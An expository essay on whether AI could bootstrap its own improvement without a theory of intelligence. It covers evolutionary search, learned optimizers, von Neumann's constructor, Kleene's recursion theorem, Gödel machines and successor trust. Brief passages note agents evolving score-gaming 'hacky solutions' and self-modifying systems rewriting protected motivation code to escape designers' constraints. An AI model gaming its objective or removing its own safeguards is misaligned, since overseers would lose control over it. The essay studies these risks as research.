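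A search can sometimes exploit a structure that nobody knows about. Suppose a machine has 20 parts, and each correct part adds one point to the score of the whole machine. A designer who didn't know this could start from any design, change one part at a time, and keep each change that raised the score. This would find the best design in 21 tests, one for the starting design and one for each part. Ashby thought that many real problems were similar, because small changes in nature usually have small effects. He noted that stock-breeders make faster progress when this is true of the genes they are selecting. In chess, by contrast, moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position.

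It is an open question how readily variation and selection could improve the design of a mind. Yudkowsky's example of an eye that is useless without all five of its genes is the worst case, and Eurisko's control code was not much better, since every change to it caused a bug. Eurisko's simulated animals are a more hopeful case, because the program gained some knowledge of the problem's structure from its record of past successes in the search.

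### Does the designer's understanding come in by the back door?

A sceptic can say that a genetic algorithm only hides the designer's understanding. The designer has to choose the encoding, which determines what a small change to a design can be. Lenat needed about six years to find a form for Eurisko's heuristics in which small changes tended to make sense. The designer also has to write the fitness test. Hahm, in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* (2022), points out that there is no widely agreed measure of intelligence, either among people or across species. He adds that when agents are selected by a single score, they tend to evolve "hacky solutions" that raise the score and lose much of their generality.

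The sceptic is right about the encoding, but the knowledge that goes into it can fall far short of a theory of intelligence. Encodings can also improve during a search. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes how he and his colleagues evolved networks that encoded pictures, while people kept changing the goal. The networks became smaller and more modular, and random changes to them were much more likely to produce sensible pictures than nonsense. A change might enlarge both eyes in a face or turn a smile into a frown. In another of his experiments, however, networks that had evolved under selection for novel behaviour adapted to new tasks no faster than others, although their encodings had seemed better suited to change.

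The main reply to the point about the test is that natural evolution produced human intelligence without ever measuring it. Organisms were selected only by whether they left descendants. The AI researcher Jeff Clune thinks that measuring intelligence directly might even have hindered its evolution. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those with the best scores on an IQ test. All the bacteria would fail, and the test would be useless until something with the intelligence of a child had already evolved. A test can also mislead. Someone who tried to invent the microwave oven by rewarding devices that heated food faster would not have funded the radar research that led to it.

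Evolution's success does not show that intelligence was a likely result, or that anyone could have enough computing power to produce it that way again. Clune himself describes the computation evolution needed as "unfathomable", and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have examined whether computers could ever repeat the process. Evolution also took place under existing laws of physics and chemistry, whereas the author of a simulation has to write every law governing the simulated creatures.

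### Simulations without a score for intelligence

Some researchers have tried to imitate this feature of evolution by removing the explicit fitness function. In the simulation that Hahm proposes, nobody ranks the agents. The world contains a fixed stock of virtual atoms, which agents must consume to maintain their bodies, grow and reproduce. When an agent dies, its atoms return to the environment. Agents that find enough atoms to reproduce leave descendants, and the rest die out.

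The designer must still specify a great deal by hand. A simulated world has no light or smell unless somebody programs it, so the designer must decide which senses are possible and how many atoms are needed to build, for example, a light receptor. The designer must also make motives such as hunger and a sex drive possible, because agents without them would have no reason to eat or reproduce. More importantly, Hahm's agents all run on a general-purpose AI framework that somebody has already designed, and evolution adjusts their bodies and the details of their thinking. The proposal therefore depends on already having solved much of the problem that a seed AI would face. Hahm expects the simulation at least to yield increasingly prolific species, but species can be prolific without being intelligent, as bacteria are.

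Clune wants to automate much more of the work. He proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" with three pillars, each of which takes over a task that researchers usually do themselves. The first searches for the architecture of a neural network, meaning how its units connect. By 2019, such searches had found architectures that beat the best human designs on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test. The second searches for the algorithm by which the network learns. The third, which Clune considers the hardest, generates the environments in which the network learns.

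Clune thinks the last pillar is necessary because earlier simulations of artificial life never led to the explosion of complexity their makers hoped for. The creatures evolved in a world that stayed the same. He says an agent will not learn to write poetry by playing virtual football, however long it practises.

He and his colleagues tried to overcome this with a program called POET, which begins with one simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. When the robot does well enough, POET copies the course with a small change, such as a wider gap or a taller tree stump, and gives the new course its own robot. It discards courses that are too hard for every robot or too easy for any of them. It also moves robots between courses. In many cases a robot got stuck in a poor way of crossing its course until a robot from elsewhere replaced it and eventually did much better. POET scores robots only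 on how well they cross a course and has no measure of general ability. But it can vary only the hills, gaps and stumps, so the robots can learn little except how to get past them.

Clune admits that his approach still needs some building blocks from human designers, but he is betting that they will be fewer and easier to find than those needed to design a mind by hand. He also says that it needs no definition of general AI, because "we will know it when we see it". That may be true of people looking for a mind roughly like their own, but it is less help to a machine that has to recognise a successor more intelligent than itself. Such a machine could compare candidates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine do when they select changes to code. It would then need some reason to think that success on those tasks meant greater intelligence in general,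 and formal measures of intelligence are supposed to provide that reason.

Clune does not want his approach called evolutionary, because other optimization methods could run the search just as well. He argues that the search can be slow and wasteful as long as it produces a system that learns quickly on its own. Natural selection was slow and wasteful too, but it produced people, who learn most of what they know instead of inheriting it in their genes.

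## The view that learning supplies the knowledge

A machine that learns gets most of its knowledge from sources other than its makers. Premise 3 relies on the makers' lack of a theory of intelligence, but that lack need not limit the machine. The machine may acquire only know-how, not a theory of intelligence, but human researchers don't have such a theory either.

### A pupil its teacher does not understand

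Turing meant his child machine to be taught. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Programmers would have to write only the mechanism, and education would supply the rest. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine, but still to be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary programming, by contrast, he thought the aim was to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

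Because rewards and punishments convey so little information, Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter. A hundred-letter sentence can therefore give a pupil who understands it about a hundred times as much information as a single reward.

Schooling explains how a machine could catch up with its teachers even if they don't know how its mind works, but not how it could overtake them.

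### Building a mind without a theory

*Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, which Muehlhauser wrote with Anna Salamon for a book published in 2012, distinguishes kinds of AI by how well their makers understand them. Programmers write the code of a "transparent" AI explicitly and largely understand it. The creators of an "opaque" AI lack that understanding, for instance because different teams wrote its many modules for different purposes. According to the draft, nobody knows what groundwork will be needed to understand general intelligence. One reader objected that this matters only for transparent AI, since people may create opaque AI before they understand general intelligence and might still not understand it afterwards.

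Today's large neural networks are opaque for another reason. Their makers write a fairly short training program, which then sets billions of numbers inside the network. The makers understand the program much better than they understand the numbers. This weakens Allen and Greaves's claim that human-level software would require a deep theory of cognition. But as Bishop pointed out, such a machine may understand itself no better than its makers do, so it would have to improve itself by a method that doesn't require that understanding.

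Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods based on search and learning have usually beaten methods based on built-in human knowledge. He recalls that the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge helps at first, but that progress then levels off until someone applies much more computation to search and learning. He wants researchers to build in only methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

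If Sutton is right, not knowing how minds work has held AI back less than one would expect. But all his examples have a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word. People also had to invent the general methods and find out which ones improve with more computation. Sutton attributes his lesson ultimately to the falling cost of computing, so the lesson may not apply to a machine that has to improve itself on a fixed amount of hardware.

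### Directions instead of rankings

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which uses their errors much more efficiently than a genetic algorithm could. Training changes a network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to lower the loss. A toy network might have two parameters, a and b, and an output of a + 2b that should be 5. If both parameters start at 1, the output is 3. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 4.

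Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, which is −4 for a and −8 for b. Both should therefore increase, b by twice as much as a. Subtracting a tenth of each rate from its parameter raises a to 1.4 and b to 1.8, which makes the output exactly 5. Real networks need many such steps because each rate is accurate only for small changes.

A genetic algorithm would use the loss of 4 only to rank this candidate against others, which yields a few bits of information per generation, regardless of the number of parameters. Gradient descent uses an algorithm called backpropagation, which finds the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, for all parameters at once. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. Finding the same rates by changing one parameter at a time would take about a billion runs for a network with a billion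 parameters. The rates all come from the same few training examples, so they are not a billion independent facts, but they allow those examples to be used to adjust every parameter at once.

Gradient descent also makes many coordinated changes in one step, which blind variation rarely does. But it works only if small changes have small, measurable effects on the loss. It would not help with a machine that fails completely unless all 20 of its parts are right. There is also no gradient for replacing "and" with "or", as Eurisko did in one of its rules. In practice, gradient descent improves a network's knowledge and abilities within a design that people have chosen. To improve the design as well, the network must learn something about designing AI.

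### Starting from the literature

A language model learns by predicting how texts continue, using an enormous quantity of human writing that includes textbooks and papers on AI, the code that goes with them, and forum discussions about why someone's network failed to train. To predict these texts well, the model has to absorb much of what they contain. Language models start by reading, whereas Lenat had thought people would need to enter a great deal of everyday knowledge by hand before a machine could learn much that way.

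A new model therefore starts with roughly the know-how that human researchers have, though with some large gaps. Companies keep many of their methods secret, researchers seldom publish failed experiments, and nobody becomes a good researcher just by reading papers. Developers try to fill some of these gaps by also training models on practical tasks, and laboratories report that AI systems now do a growing share of their research.

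Strictly speaking, premise 3 still holds, because the literature doesn't contain a theory of intelligence. But the argument wrongly assumes that a system without a theory has to search blindly. Human researchers have no such theory and have still made steady progress. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. They attribute this largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If most progress consists of small changes, then know-how can raise the fraction of attempts that succeed enough to make the search feasible.

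### A learned rule for learning

Researchers can also train a machine to learn better without relying on the literature. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) does this for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's parameters. Most developers use optimizers that people designed, such as AdamW. Celo2 replaces the core of the rule with a tiny neural network of two layers with eight units each. For each parameter of the larger network being trained, this small network takes a summary of recent gradients and outputs a change.

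The team trained Celo2 on four image classification tasks, using 8-by-8-pixel images. Training took 4.5 hours on a graphics processor. Training VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer, took the equivalent of 4,000 months on one of Google's AI chips, and VeLO did not work well for models with more than 600 million parameters.

The team then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those it had been trained on. Training stayed stable, and Moudgil and colleagues found the results competitive with AdamW's after the same amount of tuning. On a large image recognition task, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. It also roughly matched AdamW at training systems to play Atari games, although it had not been trained on any games.

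People still supplied much of the method. They chose the size of the steps by trying several values for each task, and they rescaled the tiny network's outputs. They also added a step that strengthens rare directions in each update, which they borrowed from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. The team trained a 124-million-parameter language model with Muon and then with a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in its learned rule. The final loss was 3.3564 with Muon and 3.3559 with Celo2, so the learned rule gave practically no advantage in this comparison.

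Some of the human choices mattered much more. In a test on a smaller language model, training Celo2 on randomly rescaled versions of its tasks reduced the loss from 4.42 to 3.81. So far, the machine has learned a rule about as good as the best human one, within a framework that people designed. It has not improved that framework, and nobody used the resulting language models to design a better Celo2.

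Celo2 also combines gradients with variation and selection. Its learned rule uses the gradient of every parameter, but the team trained the rule with an evolution strategy, which tests random variations of the rule and uses the results to estimate how to change it.

Work on reinforcement learning has had similar difficulties. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a way to learn an entire update rule from data, including what the system should try to predict. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that attempts with minimal built-in structure had not yet succeeded. Its own method learned just one function within an existing mathematical framework. The researchers then studied that function and used what they learned to write a new algorithm by hand, so the machine found something useful before people understood it. It is hard to tell which approach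 is most promising because hardly anyone had compared them, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues complain in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025).

### Improvement through code, data and cooperation

The bootstrapping problem assumes that a system improves by changing its design. Genewein and colleagues call this "genetic" improvement, by analogy with biological evolution, and give better code, network designs and chips as examples. They argue that AI could also improve itself through data and cooperation.

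Improvement through data, which they call "memetic", resembles human culture. An AI system produces proofs, software tools or notes that save effort later, and its successors can use them or train on them. One of their examples is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses both to look several moves ahead, and chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the games' results, and the better network makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero became superhuman this way without a change to its design.

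"Cooperative" improvement comes from the division of labour. Specialists do the same work with fewer resources, and the group can use the savings to grow and specialise further. Even with every relevant textbook, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear how much AI systems would gain from dividing labour. Today's groups of AI agents benefit mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial.

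Proponents of this view think that culture and cooperation have done much more than genes to increase human abilities in the recent past. People became better at mathematics without understanding or altering their brains. This is probably the best historical argument against the bootstrapping objection, because a long series of improvements required no theory of intelligence.

AlphaZero had exact rules and an undisputed result for every game, so its success is limited evidence about learning in other fields. Models that train naively on their own output can stop improving or even get worse. Genewein and colleagues suggest spending extra computation to improve the output before training on it, as AlphaZero did with its search. But this requires a way to tell which outputs are better, and most intellectual work has no clear result like a game's. They also say that a system's design limits how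 intelligent it can become, even with ideal data. Improvement through data alone would eventually reach that limit.

### Are efficient learners narrow learners?

The limit comes from a trade-off that affects all learning. Suppose a learner has to predict which designs of the 20-part machine will work. If it makes no assumptions, it has to test all 1,048,576 of them. If it assumes that a single part determines whether the machine works, there are only 40 possible rules, two for each part, because the machine might work only with that part or only without it. Six well-chosen tests are then enough to find the right rule. But if the machine really needs two parts together, this learner will never find the right rule, however many tests it runs.

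Researchers call such assumptions inductive biases. Genewein and colleagues argue that practical learning depends on them, because a search without them soon needs too much data and computation. Strong biases reduce these needs, but they usually limit how well a system can perform across all kinds of task, and more computation cannot remove that limit. A sceptic could conclude that learning will take the first system only as far as its makers' design allows, and that to go further it will need the theory of intelligence it lacks.

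One reply is that a system can learn its biases too. Genewein and colleagues accept that large, general datasets can supply them, although they expect the returns to diminish eventually. Celo2 suggests that a restricted learner can still be general. Its network did better with eight units per layer than with four, 16 or 32, and what it learned from tiny pictures also worked for language and games.

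Human brains, a more important example, learn quickly from little data, so they must have strong biases, but those biases have not prevented people from doing AI research. People can also build learners with biases unlike their own, as they do whenever they design a neural network. A machine could presumably do the same, so the limits of its own learning would not necessarily apply to its successor. The trade-off means that every learner probably has a limit, but it gives no reason to think that the limit would prevent a first improvement.

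### Going beyond what people have written

Even a learner with no such limit could run out of things to learn from people. A model that predicted human writing perfectly might still produce only the kind of thing people write. Models are also growing faster than the supply of useful new text. Genewein and colleagues mention an estimate that developers could run out of such text within this decade. Simulations and self-generated data could replace human text, but only where they are good enough to learn from.

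Sutton's lesson poses a problem for this part of the learning view. A language model learns by a general method, as he advises, but what it learns is largely human discoveries. If building such discoveries into a system eventually holds it back, learning them from text might too. AlphaZero, which learned from its own games, is closer to what he recommends.

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, has proposed a deeper limit called the abstraction barrier. On this hypothesis, AI trained mainly on human writing can combine existing concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. The report illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on the usual quantity of text, but with no science after Newton's predecessors. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity.

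They are probably right, but nobody alive before Newton could have done so either. It took physicists more than two centuries, with new mathematics and observations. A fairer test would let the model make observations and write down its results for later models to build on. Lerchner argues that only a being with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world in new ways. This claim about minds is contested, and the thought experiment does little to support it.

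Genewein and colleagues also point out that new concepts need testing against reality, which can be slow when the tests involve chemicals or living things. AI research has an advantage here because many of its experiments are computer programs. A system that proposes a new optimizer can train a small network with it, measure the loss, and so learn from results no person has written about. Large experiments remain slow and expensive, but Celo2 is an encouraging example of tiny experiments providing useful guidance about much larger models.

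AI systems trained on human writing have already found things that people had not. Genewein and colleagues cite a language model that, working with an evolutionary search, found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to chip circuits. A defender of the abstraction barrier can say that these results use only existing concepts. That may be true, but most of the small changes that have made AI training cheaper each year also use only existing concepts. To begin improving itself, a system needs only a useful change that nobody has tried, not a concept that no person could have formed. Human researchers with much the same know-how regularly find such changes.

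## The view that self-improvement runs down below a threshold

A first improvement might not lead to many more. Lenat's AM and Eurisko both made progress and then stalled. Some people think self-improvement usually runs down like this when the system starts below some threshold of ability, though they disagree about what the threshold is.

### Von Neumann's critical size

The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on it at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Von Neumann began with two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and rules for assembling it. This suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. But living organisms reproduce, and evolution has produced organisms far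 more complicated than their ancestors.

John von Neumann concluded that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build machines simpler than itself. Above that minimum, a machine can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions for machines made from a dozen or two simple kinds of part, such as artificial neurons and muscles. He admitted that he had no proper definition of complexity, but he used the word to mean roughly the difficulty of what a machine can do.

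Copying alone does not put a machine above the threshold. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered it trivial, because crystals do it without becoming more complex. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain his own design, which has three parts and a tape that carries a description:

1. **The constructor** reads any description and builds the machine it describes from loose parts.
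2. **The copier** duplicates any tape without interpreting it.
3. **The controller** has the copier duplicate the tape, has the constructor build a machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine.

If the tape describes these three parts, the machine builds another like itself, complete with its own tape. A description that had to include a description of itself would never end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the tape twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy.

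Suppose the tape also describes a fourth part that does some other job. Random changes to the first three parts usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but if a random change to the tape alters the fourth part, the machine builds offspring with the altered part, and they pass it on. *From Idea to Reality* points out that evolution could then produce machines that perform increasingly complex tasks besides copying themselves.

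Von Neumann's design removes one general reason for thinking that a machine cannot make anything better than itself. But his constructor only builds what its tape describes. It doesn't design the tapes, and better ones come from random changes and selection. His threshold therefore applies to building, and software passes it easily, since an ordinary computer can copy a program, alter the copy and run it. Passing it doesn't solve the bootstrapping problem, which is about where a better description would come from.

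### Hall's universal learner

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall looked for a similar threshold in learning. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) reports that many AI researchers dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Their evidence was that, for decades, one learning program after another had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall accepts that those programs had limits but asks whether every possible program must have them.

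Hall compares learning with computing. Given enough time and memory, any computer above a fairly low level of complexity can compute whatever any other computer can. He asks whether some level of learning ability is universal in a similar way, so that a program at that level could go on improving itself indefinitely. Human-level intelligence might not be enough, he argues, because people might be able to build a machine equal to themselves without either being able to improve forever. He adds that if computers kept getting faster at the usual rate, a human-level AI would run a thousand times faster after ten years and could take a college course in ten minutes, but it might still have the same limits.

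Hall first considers the case against universality. Chimpanzees learn many things, but they will never build an AI even as intelligent as a chimpanzee. People learn most rapidly in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. When Hall wrote, AI programs that learned from experience could do so only within a field their makers had defined, while more general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. Another argument is that efficient learners must have strong biases and so must be narrow.

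On the other side, Hall cites Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that provably finds any regularity in a sequence of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but he sees no barrier to better and better approximations. He also thinks that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, because each new structure increases the number of possible next steps. Since it didn't, he reasons that it must have some way of keeping the search manageable, which people might be able to copy in software. Finally, he suspects that our ancestors crossed a threshold, because humans and chimpanzees are genetically very similar, yet only humans have spread across the planet by inventing things.

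Hall finds science the most convincing example. An individual scientist has a limited memory, becomes set in their ways and eventually dies, but a scientific community can keep learning. Because its members have different biases, it can try many of them until one fits the problem. Hall sees no upper limit to what such a community could learn. He concludes that human-level machines could reach universality too, but only as a community whose members were as capable as research scientists. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion to start more slowly than others feared.

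A few centuries of progress cannot show that science has no upper limit, and science also gained people, money and instruments along the way. If Hall is right about the community, the threshold is also expensive to reach, because it requires many human-level agents, which nobody can afford according to premise 4. But he sets a very high standard, since a seed AI does not need to improve without limit to start. The programs that prompted talk of a bootstrap fallacy improved before they stalled, so they are better evidence that improvement runs down than that it cannot begin.

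### A program that contains its own description

Zhang and colleagues propose a different threshold. They think self-improvement can last only if the system can introspect, which they define as simulating its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They mean a computational ability and make no claim about consciousness.

They start from the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Kleene proved that for any mechanical procedure that turns every program into some program, at least one program behaves the same before and after the procedure changes it. For instance, a procedure might turn each program into a second program that prints the text of the first. Some program must then behave the same as the second program made from it, which means that it prints its own text.

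An instruction in English can do the same thing:

Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction. A version in the programming language Python is

`c='c=%r;print(c%%c)';print(c%c)`

The first half stores a template under the name c. The second half prints the template with its gap filled by a quoted copy of the template. Like von Neumann's tape, the template is used once as instructions and once as material to copy.

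Kleene's theorem also guarantees a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps. Zhang and colleagues add an evaluator, which scores the simulated run, and a modifier, which uses the score to rewrite the code, so the program outputs its own successor. The steps must be limited because the theorem covers only procedures that always finish, and an unlimited simulation might not.

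### What the theorems prove

Their first main theorem is that this program can reach any source code through a finite series of changes to itself, and that every part of it can change. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts in order. Reaching a particular text of only 300 bits could take about 10⁹⁰ changes. The theorem therefore shows that every improvement is reachable, but not that the program could find one.

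A second theorem, in the other direction, shows that if a finite program can make any change to any part of itself and still have that ability afterwards, it must contain a description of its whole working body and some way to read it. The theorem assumes that the program works out each change itself and gets no copy of its code from outside.

They also prove that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out general procedures for deciding almost any question about what programs do. The result doesn't prevent a system from judging particular programs correctly, just as mathematicians prove many theorems without a general method for doing so.

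The claim that sustained self-improvement requires introspection is still a conjecture, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They add that introspection would not guarantee better performance, partly because they think even a system with a perfect model of itself could undergo model collapse. In model collapse, models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data.

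The conjecture requires much more than the second theorem. The theorem requires only a self-description, while the conjecture requires a model that predicts how changes will affect behaviour. The self-printing Python program has a perfect description of itself but cannot predict the effect of changing a single character. Similarly, a person can have their genome sequence without knowing which letters to change.

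The assumption about outside help also excludes most real software, since a program can usually read its own code from a disk. Zhang and colleagues would say such a system is not fully autonomous. But a disk does not supply ideas, and a system that needed only its own files from outside could still improve itself without human researchers.

Zhang and colleagues say today's language models are capable only of "quasi-introspection", or partial and unreliable self-knowledge. They cite evidence that larger models are better at judging whether their own answers are correct. Evidence on whether models have special access to their own workings is mixed. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after being trained on examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models and found no such advantage when the models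 judged grammar. When models try to correct their own reasoning, their improvement also tends to plateau quickly.

They suggest that this is partly because a language model normally cannot read or change the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. There are far too many of them for it to take in at once. A program called the Gödel Agent rewrites the code that directs a language model but leaves the model itself unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show that current models have crossed the threshold, which leaves open whether they have.

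### Building a successor instead of changing oneself

Even if the threshold exists, it may apply only to a system that rewrites itself. A system could instead design a separate successor. Von Neumann's builder needs a description of the machine it is building, and that machine need not resemble the builder. Human researchers, for example, improve language models every year without being able to read their own neurons.

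An AI system could work the same way. It could read the code that trained it, change the training method, and train a new model from scratch, without examining the numbers inside its own network. The new model could then do the same. Each model would need to know how to build models, but would not need a description of its own network.

Self-knowledge would still help. If the system is the best available design, it is the natural starting point for the next one, and its typical mistakes suggest what to fix. But it could discover those mistakes by testing a copy of itself, as an outside engineer would. Zhang and colleagues could correctly reply that the system being improved includes the training code, so it still needs a description of itself. However, that description would consist largely of ordinary files.

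Self-knowledge matters more to a machine that has to keep working while it changes. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) designed a control system that starts from a small seed of code and improves as it works by learning models of its surroundings. It must also model itself, so that it can predict its own reactions and decide how to use its limited computing time. Their prototype learned to take part in spoken and gestural dialogue by observing people. A laboratory that trains a new model while the old one continues to run does not have to change a system while it is working.

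### Proof and performance

A system that changes itself or builds a successor has to decide which changes to accept. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, uses the strictest standard. It runs problem-solving software alongside a program that searches for proofs. Its makers give it axioms describing its hardware, its environment, its initial state and the rewards it is meant to collect. It can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that doing so now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search.

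This comparison covers everything the machine might do later, including further changes to itself, so a change that gave a quick gain but ruined later improvements would fail. Schmidhuber proved that every change the machine accepts is the best choice available by this standard, provided that its axioms are consistent and can express its goal. Zhang and colleagues' program is equivalent to the Gödel machine when its evaluator is a proof checker and its modifier is a proof searcher.

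The proof requirement makes the bootstrapping problem harder, because somebody has to write axioms from which the machine can prove that a specific change will help. For changes that raise intelligence, such axioms would have to contain something close to a theory of intelligence. Without a proof, the machine keeps its original software, even if a small change would improve it. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would let the machine prove that a new way of training a neural network will produce a better AI researcher.

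In practice, developers use tests. Zhang and colleagues report that recent self-improving systems no longer rely on proof, and the Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes according to how well they perform. Testing avoids the need for a theory, but a version that scores well now may be a poor starting point for later changes. The Huxley Gödel Machine addresses this by estimating how well a version's whole line of descendants will perform.

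Tests can also miss rare faults. If a change causes a fault in one task in 1,000, then 100 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. It takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Such faults can accumulate. If each accepted change has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious hidden fault, the chance that 100 changes introduce none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A series of apparent improvements could therefore leave a system worse off. Keeping old versions reduces the danger considerably, because the system can go back to one when a fault appears.

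### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

A more capable successor may also behave in ways that no test has covered. In the interview *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019), DeepMind safety researcher Ramana Kumar described the aim as an agent that can build a second agent too capable for people to reason directly about its safety. People would have to trust the first agent to do that reasoning for them. Kumar did not think it would help to permit only safe kinds of change, such as memory upgrades, because working out which kinds are safe would probably take enough understanding to solve the whole problem.

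The first agent has a similar difficulty because it cannot work out everything a more intelligent successor will do, but it may not need to. The programmers of the chess computer that beat Kasparov could not predict its moves, yet they had good reason to expect strong play because they knew what it was designed to achieve and had watched it win other games.

Self-improvement could also run down if an agent insists on proof that its successor can be trusted. A consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that, as a result, an agent that trusts only what it can prove cannot fully certify a successor that reasons by the same rules. It could certify one that uses weaker rules, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Zhang and colleagues settle for approximate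 trust, based on simulating the successor for a limited time.

Another approach is to protect the most important parts from change. Nivel and colleagues prevent their system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because such a rewrite might let it escape its designers' constraints. But Zhang and colleagues' first theorem implies that a rule stored in code a program can rewrite lasts only as long as the program keeps it, so a reliable barrier has to be somewhere the program cannot write to.

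These difficulties have more to do with whether self-improvement would be safe than with whether it could start. Both people and AI systems can build a more capable system without good reason to trust it. But caution may raise the threshold. Yudkowsky expects that a project requiring its AI to prove that each change preserves important qualities of its design would have to wait until the AI was better at computer science. Less careful projects could start sooner.

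### The first step and the later ones

A system could overcome all these obstacles once and still slow down afterwards. In a comment on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a reader called antigonus proposed a function that helps to show why. Let f(x, y) be the time that a designer of intelligence x needs to build a system of intelligence y. People often say that more intelligent designers are better at designing intelligence, which means that f(x, y) falls as x rises and y stays the same. But an intelligence explosion requires f(x, x + 1) to fall as x rises, so each designer has to build its successor faster than its predecessor built it. Antigonus thought that Bostrom, among others, had confused the two claims.

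Suppose, for example, that

f(x, y) = 2^((y − 100)/10) / (x/100) years.

The intelligence levels are arbitrary numbers, with the first system at 100. Each ten-point increase in the target level doubles the design work, and a designer's speed is proportional to its intelligence.

| Designer's level | Years to build a system ten points higher | Years to build a system at level 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
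| 110 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 120 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The right-hand column falls, which shows that a more intelligent designer does the same task faster. But each step takes longer than the last, because the work doubles each time while the designer's speed rises by only about a tenth. Going from 100 to 130 in three steps takes 12.3 years, although the first designer could have built a system at level 130 directly in 8. That result depends partly on assuming that each designer starts from scratch. Building on its predecessor's work would shorten the later steps.

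The outcome reverses if a designer's speed quadruples with every ten points. The steps would then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and any number of them would take less than four years in total. Nobody knows which numbers are closer to the truth for real systems, and there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence.

The first step takes two years in both examples, so the bootstrapping objection is false in both. For the objection to hold, f(x, y) would have to be impractically large for every y above x, where x is the level of the first system. Neither example has a threshold, because the steps keep getting longer in one and shorter in the other. A threshold requires the value of extra intelligence to change at some level, as it would if systems below that level were almost useless at AI research.

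### How little might be enough

Good's argument began with a machine that surpasses people at everything, but Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion needs far less. To estimate the minimum, he compares two processes that had not started one by 2013, when he was writing. Natural selection has no foresight, but it acted on between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms, by one estimate, before producing humans. Computer scientists had applied much more intelligence to the problem, but had tried far fewer designs in about sixty years.

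That leaves open the possibility of an AI that is less intelligent than a computer scientist but makes many more attempts, and that searches more efficiently than natural selection. It could also use each improvement to look for the next one. Natural selection could not do this, because it did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose later mutations.

Some self-applied improvements run down. An optimizing compiler translates programs into machine code that runs faster. If it compiles itself, it runs faster but still produces the same code as before, so compiling itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky's median guess is that an intelligence explosion would take much more than a better compiler or genetic algorithm, but significantly less than an AI with von Neumann's ability that could explore computer science faster and more widely than any human designers have. He thinks that if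 even that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not build it either.

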